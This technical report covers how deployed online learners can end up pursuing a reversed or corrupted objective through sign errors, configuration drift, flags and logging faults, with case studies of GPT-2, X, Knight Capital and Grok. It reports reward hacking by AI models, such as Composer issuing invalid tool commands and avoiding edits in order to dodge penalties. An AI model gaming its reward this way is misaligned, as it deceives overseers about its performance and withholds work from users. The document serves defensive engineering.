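# Operational Safeguards for Deployed Online-Learning Systems

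## What an online learner is, and how its objective can be reversed

An online learner is a computer system that updates its decision rule from results while it is in use. News sites use online learners to order their stories, advertising firms use them to choose landing pages, and at least one maker of programming tools uses them to improve the models that write code for its customers. The learner's current rule, called its policy, picks an action for a given situation. Training adjusts the policy to maximize one number, the reward, which might measure clicks, revenue or accepted suggestions.

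People write the definition of the reward, the code that records it and the settings that control both, and the learner derives its policy from these. An error in any of them can therefore change what the system works towards. In the worst case, the error reverses the objective, and the learner gets steadily better at producing the results its builders wanted to avoid, while the software runs normally and raises no error. Operational safeguards are the practices that catch such a fault or limit the damage. They include tests before release, staged rollout, monitoring, alarms, a way to stop the learner and restore an earlier state, and rehearsals.

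Few of these failures are publicly documented. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) built a general-purpose online learner at Microsoft after running into many such problems. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, their paper describing the system, notes that failures of this kind typically go unpublished. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from related systems. For example, the reversal described below happened in a research training run.

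### The learning loop

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) explains the loop with a simplified news site. The site has some information about each visitor, such as location and time of day, which is called the context. It chooses one of four topics (politics, sports, tech or arts) and shows the visitor the top headline for that topic. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks within 20 seconds and 0 otherwise. Typically, 2% to 5% of headlines get a click.

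The site can record a visitor's response only to the headline it showed. If it always showed the topic its current policy ranks highest, it would gather no evidence about the other topics and would keep reinforcing its early mistakes. So it sometimes chooses at random. In the simplest scheme, it picks a topic uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise follows its current best policy. MSN, Microsoft's news portal, ran the system of Agarwal and colleagues with ε at 33%. With four topics, the highest-ranked one then has about a 75% chance of appearing and each of the others about 8%.

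When the system chooses an action, it logs the context x, the action a and the propensity p, which is the probability with which it chose that action. The reward r arrives later, often by a separate route, and a joining service adds it to the record of the decision. The service waits for a fixed time, called the join window (ten minutes at MSN), and enters a default reward, such as 0, if no click has come by then. The wait has to be the same for every action because some headlines attract clicks faster than others, and a learner that used results as they arrived would favour the faster ones.

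From these records the learner can estimate how any other policy would have done, including one that has never run. The method is inverse propensity scoring:

score(π) = (1/N) × the sum of r/p over all records in which policy π would have chosen the logged action

Here N is the total number of records. A click on a topic that had an 8.25% chance of appearing counts as about 12 clicks, and a click on the favourite counts as 1.3. The weights correct for some choices being rare, so the score is right on average. The learner looks for the policy with the highest score, the system deploys it, and the new policy produces the next batch of records.

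MSN deployed a new model every five minutes on a page that served tens of millions of users. In a two-week test on one segment of the page, Agarwal and colleagues found that the models' ordering got over 25% more clicks per view than the editors' ordering.

Developers have since applied online learning to large language models. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the loop behind Composer, a coding model in the code editor Cursor. Cursor's team turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, runs a set of tests and deploys the result, as often as every five hours. The editor's autocomplete model, which handles more than 400 million requests a day, also learns from the suggestions that users accept and reject. Cursor calls the approach unusual because most other providers train on fixed data sets or paid labels and release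 a new model every few months.

### What the loop does to a fault

Suppose a code change makes the news site record every click as 0 and every missing click as 1. If a fixed model chooses the headlines, the site's reports are now wrong, but visitors see the same page as before. A fault in the serving code, such as one that sorts topics from least to most promising, would be worse, since visitors would immediately get poor headlines. But the page would be about as bad on the tenth day as on the first, because the model doesn't learn from the results.

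With an online learner, visitors at first see no effect from the backwards log because the old policy is still running. After the join window, the first mislabelled records reach the learner. A topic that 5% of visitors click now scores 0.95 and one that 2% click scores 0.98, so the learner shifts towards the second. At MSN's settings, the first policy trained on such records could have reached readers within roughly 15 minutes, and each later policy would have shifted further towards topics that get fewer clicks.

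Random choice and the propensities do not protect against a reversed objective. Random choice still supplies evidence about every topic, and the propensities still keep the estimates unbiased, so the learner finds the least-clicked headline for each kind of reader as efficiently as it would have found the most-clicked one.

This can happen without anyone editing the program. Much of a modern system's behaviour depends on its configuration, the settings that software reads while running and that change what it does without a new release. A feature flag is a setting that turns a piece of code on or off. Configuration drift occurs when live settings gradually diverge from the ones engineers reviewed, or when one server's settings gradually diverge from another's. On the news site, a setting might specify which event counts as a success, and a flag might select between an old and a new way of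 computing the reward.

In this report, "objective inversion" means a fault that makes the learner seek what its designers meant it to avoid. It is not a standard term. A missing minus sign can be enough to cause it. One application of the Microsoft system decides how many minutes to wait before rebooting an unresponsive machine in a data centre. Its reward is the negative of the machine's total downtime. Without the minus sign, the learner would look for the waiting time that keeps machines down longest.

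### OpenAI's 2019 sign flip

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the case, which occurred in a research run with live human labelling, not a public product. The team at OpenAI wanted to train GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on goals that only human judgement can define. In one task, the model had to continue short passages from novels in a positive and happy way.

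Paid labellers read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the best. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to score any continuation. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, then adjusted GPT-2 to write higher-scoring continuations. In the live version, the system kept sending fresh samples to the labellers during training and retrained the reward model on their answers 19 times per run. Labels typically came back in about 30 minutes. This set-up resembled a deployed online learner in that people's reactions to the current policy shaped the next one.

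The labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if it expressed a positive attitude.

The team refactored its code, rewriting it in a way that should have left its behaviour unchanged, but introduced a bug that flipped the sign of both the reward and a penalty for straying too far from natural text. GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the opening passage. The text was fluent, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. The labellers had no way to halt the run, and OpenAI later suggested a stop cord that any of them could pull.

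### Why the output was fluent

A crude sign error in a language model's reward would normally wreck the text. To see why it did not, one has to look at the quantity that GPT-2's training maximised:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the current policy gives to the continuation, and ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The constant β controls how strongly the objective penalizes this difference. The penalty keeps the policy close to ordinary language. When Ziegler and colleagues left the penalty out in a test with an automatic sentiment score, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

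The paper does not print the faulty code, so what follows is a reconstruction from the behaviour it describes. Suppose first that the bug negated the whole of R. The training signal becomes −r + β log(π/ρ), and the penalty has turned into a bonus for text that the original model finds improbable. The output would be gibberish, which agrees with the authors' remark that a flipped reward usually gives incoherent text. Now suppose that the bug also negated the penalty where the code computes it. The two sign changes cancel for that term and leave

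−r − β log(π/ρ)

This objective favors the lowest-scoring text that still reads like natural language, and GPT-2 produced such text. The other obvious reading is that each term changed sign exactly once, but that would leave the bonus for improbable text in place, which does not fit the fluent output.

Under the correct objective, the paper's optimal policy gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ × exp(r/β). Training therefore multiplies the original model's probability for each continuation by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. (This result comes from maximising the average of R over all probability distributions. At the maximum, r − β log(π/ρ) must be the same for every continuation, and solving for π gives the formula.) The reconstructed faulty objective replaces r with −r, so its optimum is proportional to ρ × exp(−r/β).

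A small example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. The original model writes three kinds of continuation, and β is 0.5.

| Continuation | Original probability | Reward | Share with the correct sign | Share with the reversed sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 0.70 | 1 | 95% | 10% |
| Neutral | 0.29 | 0 | 5% | 31% |
| Explicit | 0.01 | −2 | 0.003% | 59% |

With the correct sign, explicit text has a weight of 0.01 × exp(−4), or about 0.0002, and almost disappears. With the sign reversed, its weight is 0.01 × exp(4), or about 0.55, and it becomes the most common output. Halving β to 0.25 would raise its share to 99%, which is closer to what OpenAI saw. The reversed sign favoured explicit text most because the strictest rule in the labellers' instructions was to give it the lowest rating.

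Suppose the example included a fourth kind of continuation, a meaningless string with a reward of 0 and an original probability of one in a trillion. Under the reconstructed objective, its weight would stay at one in a trillion and it would practically never appear. If the penalty had become a bonus, the string would earn 0.5 × log(10¹²), or about 13.8, compared with 4.3 for the explicit text. The model would then have produced nonsense, and anyone who glanced at the output would have known that something was broken.

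The penalty preserves grammar far better than it preserves content. In their sentiment runs, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to hold the divergence at 10 nats (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). That much divergence allows a policy to write only one kind of text, even if the original model produces that kind only once in 22,000 attempts. If the reconstruction is right, more labelling would not have fixed the run either, because honest labels make the reward model more accurate, and the sign error came after the reward model.

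### Noise is a different problem

The same project also had a noisy reward. Two labellers who judged the same four sentiment continuations picked the same one only 38% of the time, against 25% for random choice. The model still learned from these labels, and in the final comparison, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

In the news site example, let m be the share of real clicks that the log misses and f the share of non-clicks that it records as clicks, and suppose that both errors occur at random. A headline with a true click rate of c then has an average recorded reward of f + J × c, where J = 1 − m − f. If the log misses 20% of clicks and records 1% of non-clicks as clicks, J is 0.79, and headlines with true rates of 5% and 2% are recorded at about 4.9% and 2.6%. The gap is smaller but the order is the same, so the learner reaches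 the same choice with more data. If the log swaps clicks and non-clicks completely, J is −1, which reverses the order and leaves the gap at its full size. This inverted reward contains as much information as a perfect one, so the learner learns the wrong goal as fast as it would have learned the right one.

The reversal can also be partial. If configuration drift caused half of the servers to log clicks backwards, and traffic reached all servers equally, J would be zero and the log would carry no information about which headline is better.

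Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out this relation for language models that learn from an automatic checker of their answers. Write b for the share of bad answers. In their simplified model it changes at the rate

db/dt = −η × (J/σ) × b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the recorded rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides the direction. Noise that leaves J above zero costs time, and at J = 0.5 training needs roughly twice as many steps. Below zero, bad answers take over. The researchers tested the prediction by training a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs while they corrupted its rewards on purpose. Accuracy on fresh problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

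According to the equation, if the reward flips late, after training has gone well, the system changes slowly at first because bad answers are rare. With a fully reversed reward, the share of bad answers grows more than a hundred times faster at 50% than at 1%. A well-trained system of this type would therefore look healthy for a while and then deteriorate quickly. An online learner that keeps choosing at random may behave differently, but the experiments did not include one.

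*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards in language-model training, all of them research rather than live services. In one study, a model scored 72% on a mathematics test after experimenters flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards. When they flipped 50%, where J is zero, the model learned nothing. In another study, researchers trained models against written marking criteria. Incomplete criteria did moderate harm, but negated criteria lowered the score from 23.4 to 2.9.

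The outcome of training depends on more than the sign of J. Under a fixed training budget, noise lowers the final result as well as the speed. More seriously, the formula assumes that errors occur at random. In an experiment with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%, because the policy could produce that word in any answer. A rising test score is also weaker evidence of a sound reward than it appears to be. One mathematics model improved by 21.4 points when trained on purely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points when trained on correct ones, though the cause is still in dispute and other model families gained little or got worse.

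### A badly chosen reward is different again

OpenAI's project also had this trouble in its summarisation task. The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to check. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time when it summarised Reddit posts and 98% of the time when it summarised news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles, although the researchers thought the human summaries were better.

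All the signs in that run were correct. The code maximised the reward the team had specified, but the specification left something out. This is the usual meaning of reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says it often involves optimising the objective exactly as written when that objective does not match what the designers intended. Any practical reward can have this problem to some degree. Slivkins calls the reward metric a convenient proxy for a long-term goal such as revenue or customer satisfaction, and a news site that uses clicks as its reward will tend to learn to show clickbait.

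Unlike a badly chosen reward, an inverted objective has a correct earlier version, which probably worked until recently. Restoring that version repairs the fault.

In a live system, a poor reward can be hard to distinguish from a fault in data handling. Jackson and colleagues report that their training process originally discarded every example in which Composer issued an invalid tool command. A failed task that ended in an invalid command therefore never earned a negative reward, and the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. This could be described as either problem. The team fixed it by counting the invalid commands as failures.

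The second example is clearer. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made to users' code, and it could not be penalized for code it did not write. It began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its rate of editing started to fall. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and rewrote the reward function. Restoring the previous week's settings would probably not have helped, because the gap seems to have been in the reward from the start.

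## How configuration and flag changes alter the objective

Restoring an earlier version repairs an inverted objective only if someone can find out what changed. Only a handful of settings determine what an online learner treats as success, so the list to check is fairly short. The table below lists these settings. When filled in for a particular system, it records each setting's live value, its unit and sign, the value the code uses when the setting is missing, and the person who approves changes.

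| Setting | What it controls | What a wrong value makes the learner do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weights and signs | How much each outcome adds to the reward or takes from it | Trade one outcome for another at the wrong rate or, with a wrong sign, seek an outcome it should avoid |
| Reward-or-cost convention | Whether the learner maximises or minimises the number it receives | Pursue the exact opposite of the whole target |
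| Default for a missing result | The number the system enters when no result arrives in time | Prefer actions that produce no result, if the default beats a typical result |
| Join window | How long the system waits for a result | Ignore outcomes that come after the window closes or, if it is too long, react late to everything |
| Filters on training examples | Which records reach the learner | Act as if the discarded outcomes never happened |
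| Exploration rate | The share of choices made at random | Keep early mistakes if it is too low, or give users too many random choices if it is too high |
| Learning rate | How far each batch of records moves the policy | Stop adapting if it is near zero, chase noise if it is too high, or learn every lesson backwards if it is negative |

The second row causes trouble because some learning libraries maximise a reward and others minimise a cost, so a number passed from one kind to the other needs exactly one change of sign. For example, one application of the Microsoft system that Agarwal and colleagues built suggests answers to people who contact technical support, and its reward is the negative of their requests for a human agent. If engineers passed that reward unchanged to a library that minimises cost, the learner would favour the answers that lead the most people to ask for a human.

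### A ranking example

Suppose a feed ranks items by adding the predicted probability of a click, weighted by +1, and the predicted probability of a report (a complaint to the site's moderators), weighted by −50. Items A and B are both fairly popular, but readers report B twenty times as often as A. Hardly anyone clicks on item C, and one reader in ten reports it.

| Item | Click probability | Report probability | Score at −50 | Score at 0 | Score at +50 |
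|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.88 | 0.12 | 1.12 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.10 | −4.99 | 0.01 | 5.01 |

The engineers now decide to store penalties as positive numbers and subtract them in the code, so the configuration changes from −50 to 50. Servers with the new code rank the items as before, but some servers still run the old code, which adds the penalty. If A and B are the only items, their order reverses on the old servers, and the click rate for the top position rises from 10% to 12%. A team that watched only clicks would see a 20% improvement and miss the rise in reports from 1 to 20 per thousand views.

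Removing the penalty also puts B ahead of A, so these two items alone can't show whether the penalty is missing or reversed. Item C can, because it comes last if the penalty is missing, since few people click on it, but first if the sign is reversed, since reports then raise an item's rank. With C first, the click rate would fall to 1%, so a reversed penalty raises clicks only while the most-reported items are also popular.

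The order of A and B depends little on the size of the penalty. Their scores are equal when 0.10 − 0.001w = 0.12 − 0.02w, which gives w ≈ 1.05. Cutting the penalty from 50 to 2 would therefore leave these two items in the same order, although many other pairs would change places.

The ranking system described so far uses fixed predictions, but an online learner could use the same formula as its reward, scoring each view 1 for a click and −50 for a report. The average rewards for A and B would then equal the scores in the table, so the learner would arrive at the same order from experience. If the sign of the report weight were wrong, it would learn the wrong order.

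### The same reversal without touching the weights

Other settings in the inventory can cancel the penalty even when the weight stays at −50. Clicks come within seconds, but a reader may take longer to file a report. If only a share q of the reports arrives before the join window closes, the average penalty per report in the learner's data is 50q. The ranking of A and B reverses when q drops below about 2%, which would be extreme for reports but is normal for slower outcomes. If a reader cancels a subscription three days later, the cancellation will always miss a ten-minute window, so a penalty on cancellations would have no effect.

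A filter can also alter the objective. An engineer who wants to keep abusive traffic out of the training data might discard every view that ended in a report. The learner would then train only on views without reports, where B looks better than A. The filter on Composer's invalid tool commands had a similar effect.

The default for a missing result is the easiest of these settings to misjudge because its meaning depends on the sign convention. A reward of 0 is the worst possible on a news site but the best possible in the application that reboots unresponsive machines, where the reward is negative downtime. If a machine never comes back, the system never receives a figure for its downtime. If the joining service then enters 0 when the window closes, the learner records a perfect result. It would come to favour whichever waiting time most often leaves machines dead, even though every sign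 in the code is correct. A large negative default would avoid this.

A wrong exploration rate can remove the evidence that would correct a mistake, though it does not reverse the objective. In the analysis by Agarwal and colleagues, the error in the estimated value of a policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√(εN), where N is the number of records and ε is the smallest probability that any action receives. An ε a hundred times smaller therefore needs a hundred times as many records for the same accuracy. A units error could cause such a drop. MSN explored at 33%, and if someone typed that as 0.33 into a field that expects percentages, each of four topics would have a minimum probability of about 0.08% instead of 8.25%. One click on a rarely shown topic would then count as roughly 1,200 clicks, and the estimates would swing with every such click.

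Learning rates usually shrink as data accumulates, so most online learners gradually respond less to new records. MSN reset the rate every day to keep up with the news, while Complex, another site that used the system, kept it constant. If a configuration change removed the daily reset, readers would notice little at first, but the learner would adapt to their interests more and more slowly. It would also be slow to unlearn what it had learned from an inverted reward.

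### X's published weights

The social network X published a formula of this kind in August 2026, when it released much of the code that ranks its For You feed, including the weights, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, explains that a model predicts about sixty things for each post and viewer, such as the probability that the viewer will like, share or report the post. A separate step multiplies the predictions by their weights and adds them up. The model learns the probabilities from data, but people set the weights. X's feed is therefore a ranking system, not an online learner, and its configuration largely defines its objective.

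The August figures below come from Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). The newer figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, who read the early December release.

| Predicted action | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
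| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

The formula adds every term, so a penalty is negative only because its stored weight is negative. As in the two-item example, a half-finished change of sign convention could turn the penalty into a reward. If the report weight lost its minus sign, it would be almost twelve times as large as the weight for copying a link, which is the largest positive weight in the table. The report penalty is so large because reports are rare, and a comment in the code explains that the weights also compensate for how often people take each action. As a result, a sign error does the most damage on the outcomes the designers most wanted to avoid.

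When a post's penalties outweigh its positive terms, X's code compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero, below the scores of all posts with non-negative totals. This floor would not guard against a reversed sign on a penalty, because the affected posts would have large positive totals.

The changes since August also show why reviewing only the edited lines isn't enough. X raised the penalty for "not interested" four times, by 29% in total, but it raised the weight for a like by 42%, so the penalty fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times. The report penalty stayed at −234, so a reviewer who looked only at that line would have seen no change, yet it fell from 468 times the weight of a like to about 331. These ratios apply to predicted probabilities, so they do not mean that one report cancels 331 likes. Nothing suggests that X made these changes by mistake.

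### Configuration drift

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience at Google and lists configuration among the sources of technical debt in machine-learning systems, meaning the extra work that short-term shortcuts create later. The paper recommends that engineers be able to write a new configuration as a small change from the previous one, that manual errors and omissions be hard to make, and that differences between configurations be easy to see.

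Live settings tend to drift from the reviewed configuration file, often after a sensible emergency edit. For example, during a wave of spam, an engineer might raise the report penalty by hand on the busiest servers while the reviewed file keeps the old value. The next routine release then either overwrites the fix or skips those servers and leaves them ranking by different rules from the rest.

Servers can also rank items differently because their code falls back on different defaults. According to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, X's open-source code at one time defined the ranking weights as configurable parameters with a default of 0.0, and the documented production values were in another repository. Zero is a natural default for a programmer to choose, but it disables a penalty. In the two-item example, a server that failed to fetch its settings would put B first and raise no error.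 It would be safer for the server to keep the last approved value or not start.

The objective can also change when an experiment expires. Suppose a team tests a penalty of −50, likes the outcome and extends the experiment to all users, but never updates the default value. When the experiment reaches its end date months later, every user goes back to the old value. A search through recent changes finds nothing because no one edited anything that day.

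Partial rollouts are more complicated because they affect a ranker and a learner differently. If one server in eight adds the penalty when it should subtract it, a ranking system shows the wrong order to one user in eight, and some of them may complain. An online learner usually pools the records from all its servers. Let s be the share of records with the wrong sign, and assume that traffic reaches all servers equally. The average weight on a report is then

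−50 × (1 − 2s)

With one server in eight wrong, this comes to −37.5. The learner still ranks A above B, and users see nothing odd. B overtakes A only when s passes about 49%, so a faulty change that spreads from server to server could look harmless for the first half of the rollout and then reverse the policy. This result depends on the assumption about traffic. If each server handles one region and the learner receives the user's location as an input, it can learn a reversed policy for the affected regions alone.

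Sending every change to all servers at once would prevent this kind of mismatch, but a bad setting would then affect everyone at the same time, as in Cloudflare's configuration outages. The section on staged release covers those outages.

Drift can also begin outside the learner's own settings. Agarwal and colleagues found that the business rules that processed the learner's choices at MSN and Complex changed over time. The code may also not show clearly what is live. Mick found that X's December release checks for labels on posts that fish for replies, and that such a label is meant to cancel the points for predicted replies. The last switch in that chain is missing from the public code, so Mick could only guess that it was on. An engineer inside a company who reads the reviewed file but doesn't query the running servers is in much the same position.

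### Hazards of feature flags

The effect of a feature flag depends on the code that reads it. Suppose a flag called "disable report penalty" is set to "no", so the penalty is on. A developer finds the double negative confusing and renames the flag "report penalty" but keeps the stored value. The "no" now turns the penalty off for everyone.

Flags can also interact. X's code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the author. This discount lowers a positive score but would raise a negative one, such as item B's, from −0.88 to −0.66. X avoids the problem because its floor lifts negative totals above zero before the discount applies. If a flag controlled the floor in a similar system and someone turned it off to simplify an experiment, every discount would raise the scores of the worst items. Separate tests of the floor and the discount would both pass, and testing every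 combination soon becomes impractical, since ten on/off flags have 1,024.

Unused code is also a hazard if a flag can still turn it on. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes an alternative scoring mode in X's code that developers have finished, tested and switched off. Such a mode may work today, but developers keep changing the code around it and have little reason to check that it still works.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

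Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost over $460 million because of a reused flag, dead code and one server that missed an update. The software, an order router, did not learn. These facts come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The router received customers' orders, which Knight called parent orders, and sent smaller child orders to trading venues to fill them. It contained an old function named Power Peg. Originally, a counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 developers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was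 complete. This did no harm for seven years because nothing called the function.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new programme for retail orders at the New York Stock Exchange. Its developers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag to activate the new code. Setting the flag to "yes" would now run the new code on an updated server, but would still run Power Peg on a server with the old code. Knight began the release on July 27, updating a few servers a day, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

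On August 1 seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which rapidly sent child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the router did not receive that information. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to some 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short.

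During the incident, Knight's staff made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers. The orders still carried the flag, so those servers started Power Peg too. Reverting the code would have been safe only if staff had also reverted the flag.

Between 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The router also lacked a control that compared the orders leaving it with the orders coming in. The account where the unexplained trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order.

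A new flag name would probably have prevented the loss, since the eighth server would have had no instruction to start Power Peg. Deleting Power Peg at any time after 2003 would probably have prevented it too. Both precautions take little work and apply directly to an online learner. Recovery would be harder for a learner, because turning off the flag would correct only future records. The policy trained on the bad records would stay in service until operators restored a checkpoint, a saved copy of the learner's earlier state.

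### Grok's outdated instructions, July 2025

Settings that carry an objective can be text as well as numbers. Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X, follows written instructions that its operators supply along with each user's post. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, in some cases without any prompting. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of Grok, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, unexpectedly brought a set of deprecated instructions back into use. The change was live for 16 hours. A copy of the statement in *groks instructies* adds that the update "triggered an unintended action" that appended the old instructions, so by this account nobody at xAI had decided to restore them.

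xAI staff traced the behaviour by ablation, removing parts of the instructions and comparing the results. They blamed three instructions to Grok: not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to understand a post's tone and reflect it in the reply, and to answer like a human and keep the exchange engaging. None of these mentions extremism, but on a thread that already contains hate speech, an instruction to match the tone amounts to an instruction to produce more of it. xAI concluded that the instructions had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown.

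This evidence is weaker than the evidence on Knight because it rests on the company's own account. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had also updated Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Because the two changes came within a few days of each other and pushed in the same direction, an outsider cannot say how much each contributed.

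The incident did not involve online learning. xAI attributed the fault to the instructions and said it responded by removing the deprecated code, restructuring the system around it and publishing the new instructions. xAI did not mention retraining the model.

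## How code errors around the learner corrupt its training signal

An online learner can train towards the wrong target even when every setting is correct, because there can be errors in the ordinary code between each decision and the record the learner trains on. *How ML Breaks*, by Papasian and Underwood, classifies the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest continuous machine-learning pipelines. Most had little to do with machine learning and more to do with running one pipeline across many computers.

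On the news site, a decision passes through six steps before it changes the policy. Any of these steps can corrupt the record, even when the learning algorithm works correctly.

| Step | What the code should do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the context | Look up the visitor's location and reading history | A failed lookup returns an error value that looks like a normal one |
| Choose a topic | Store the context, the action and the propensity together | The code stores a link to the context, which changes before training |
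| Show the page | Display the chosen headline | An editor's rule replaces the headline, and the log pairs the new headline with the old propensity |
| Join the result | Match the click to the decision after the join window | Fast results reach the learner first, and slow ones miss the window |
| Compute the reward | Turn the result into a number | A failed or missing result becomes 0, or the record disappears |
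| Train and deploy | Update the policy and send it to the servers | Some servers keep running an old policy |

### Microsoft's fault-injection study

Agarwal and colleagues group the failures they had seen into four classes:

- Partial feedback and bias: a system that does not explore reinforces its own choices, and quick results can outweigh slow ones.
- Incorrect data collection: the log differs from what the system knew or did when it made the decision.
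- Changes in the environment: readers' interests move on, or other teams change the code that handles the learner's choices. On MSN data, a policy trained on one day and then frozen earned 73% of the click rate of a fresh policy on the second day and 46% on the third.
- Weak monitoring and debugging: engineers cannot replay a live run, so they cannot tell a data fault from a fault in the learning software.

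To allow replays, the Microsoft system logs which policy made each decision, the seed of each random choice and the order in which the learner processed the records. Engineers diagnosed several faults by finding where a replay diverged from the live run. In some of these cases, the system had dropped data. Replays also led them to a bug in the learning library, described in the section on testing.

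The team used a day of MSN records to measure the effect of five faults. They randomly assigned 80% of the records to training and 20% to testing, keeping both sets in time order. They put a fault into the training data, trained a policy and used inverse propensity scoring to predict its performance. They then scored the policy on the test records and compared the result with the prediction. With correct data, the two figures always agreed to within 5%.

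| Fault | How the team simulated it | Gap between predicted and tested performance |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven reward delay | Moved the clicks on the top two articles ahead of the rest | 1.3x |
| Overridden actions | Replaced the action in 10% of the training records | 3.0x |
| Decision leaked into the features | Added a feature that marked the chosen article | 8.7x |
| Modified features | Replaced browsing history with default values in 20% of the training records | 1.2x |
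| Deleted features | Removed the readers' demographic details | 2.4x |

The researchers had met all of the last four faults in practice, but the gap sizes come from simulations on one site's data. The gap measures the forecast's error, not how many clicks the site would have lost, and none of the five faults reversed the objective. Forecast errors still matter for safety because the Microsoft system is meant to support automatic rollback when a policy scores worse than a safe alternative, and a faulty log distorts the scores that rollback would rely on.

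### Overrides and leaked decisions

Changing one record in ten makes a forecast wrong by a factor of three because the calculation divides by the propensity.

MSN's editors sometimes lock a story in place, for example when news breaks. Suppose 5% of visitors click on politics and 4% click on sports. The news site's learner explores on 33% of page views and otherwise picks politics. Editors lock sports into the top position on a random 10% of page views. For those views, the log records sports as the action but keeps the propensity of the topic the learner had picked.

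On the locked pages, the learner picks a topic with probability p and the scoring formula later divides by the same p, so the two cancel. Each of the four topics therefore adds a full 4% to the average for sports, making 16% instead of 4%. The scores become:

sports = 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 16% = 5.2%

politics = 0.9 × 5% = 4.5%

The learner now prefers sports, although readers prefer politics. With K topics, the error multiplies the locked topic's score by 0.9 + 0.1K. For 20 articles, this factor is 2.9, close to the gap of 3.0 that Microsoft measured on a page with tens of articles. The match may be a coincidence, since Agarwal and colleagues do not specify which articles replaced the originals. In this example, excluding the locked pages from training would restore the right order because the editors chose those pages at random.

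*Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities* (2026) reports a simulation in which the analysis ignored the logged propensities. The learner chose its favourite of two options 95% of the time, but the analysis assumed a propensity of 0.5 throughout. In a plain inverse-propensity score, this error would give the favourite's results almost twice their proper weight and the other option's results a tenth of theirs. The estimates were severely biased, and the 95% confidence intervals missed the true value far more often than they should have.

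An out-of-date server does not bias the scores in this way, as long as it logs the propensities of the policy it actually ran. Out-of-date models tend to cause more trouble in language-model training. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a research system where the model that generates the training records lags behind the model that learns from them, and records from models that are too old are discarded. When they alternated between kinds of task, the agents began to fail at using their tools and the reward collapsed. Training stayed stable when every batch contained all the tasks. The researchers suspect that alternating made the lag more harmful.

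The largest gap in Microsoft's table came from a feature that marked the chosen article. Suppose the four topics have click rates of 5%, 4%, 3% and 2%, and the features mark the chosen topic. A policy can learn to choose whichever topic is marked, and it will then agree with every record in the log. Its score, the average of r/p over all records, equals the sum of the four click rates, or 14%, although no real policy could do better than 5%. On the live site, the mark does not exist until after the choice, so the policy loses the input it relied on most.

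### Features that change between serving and training

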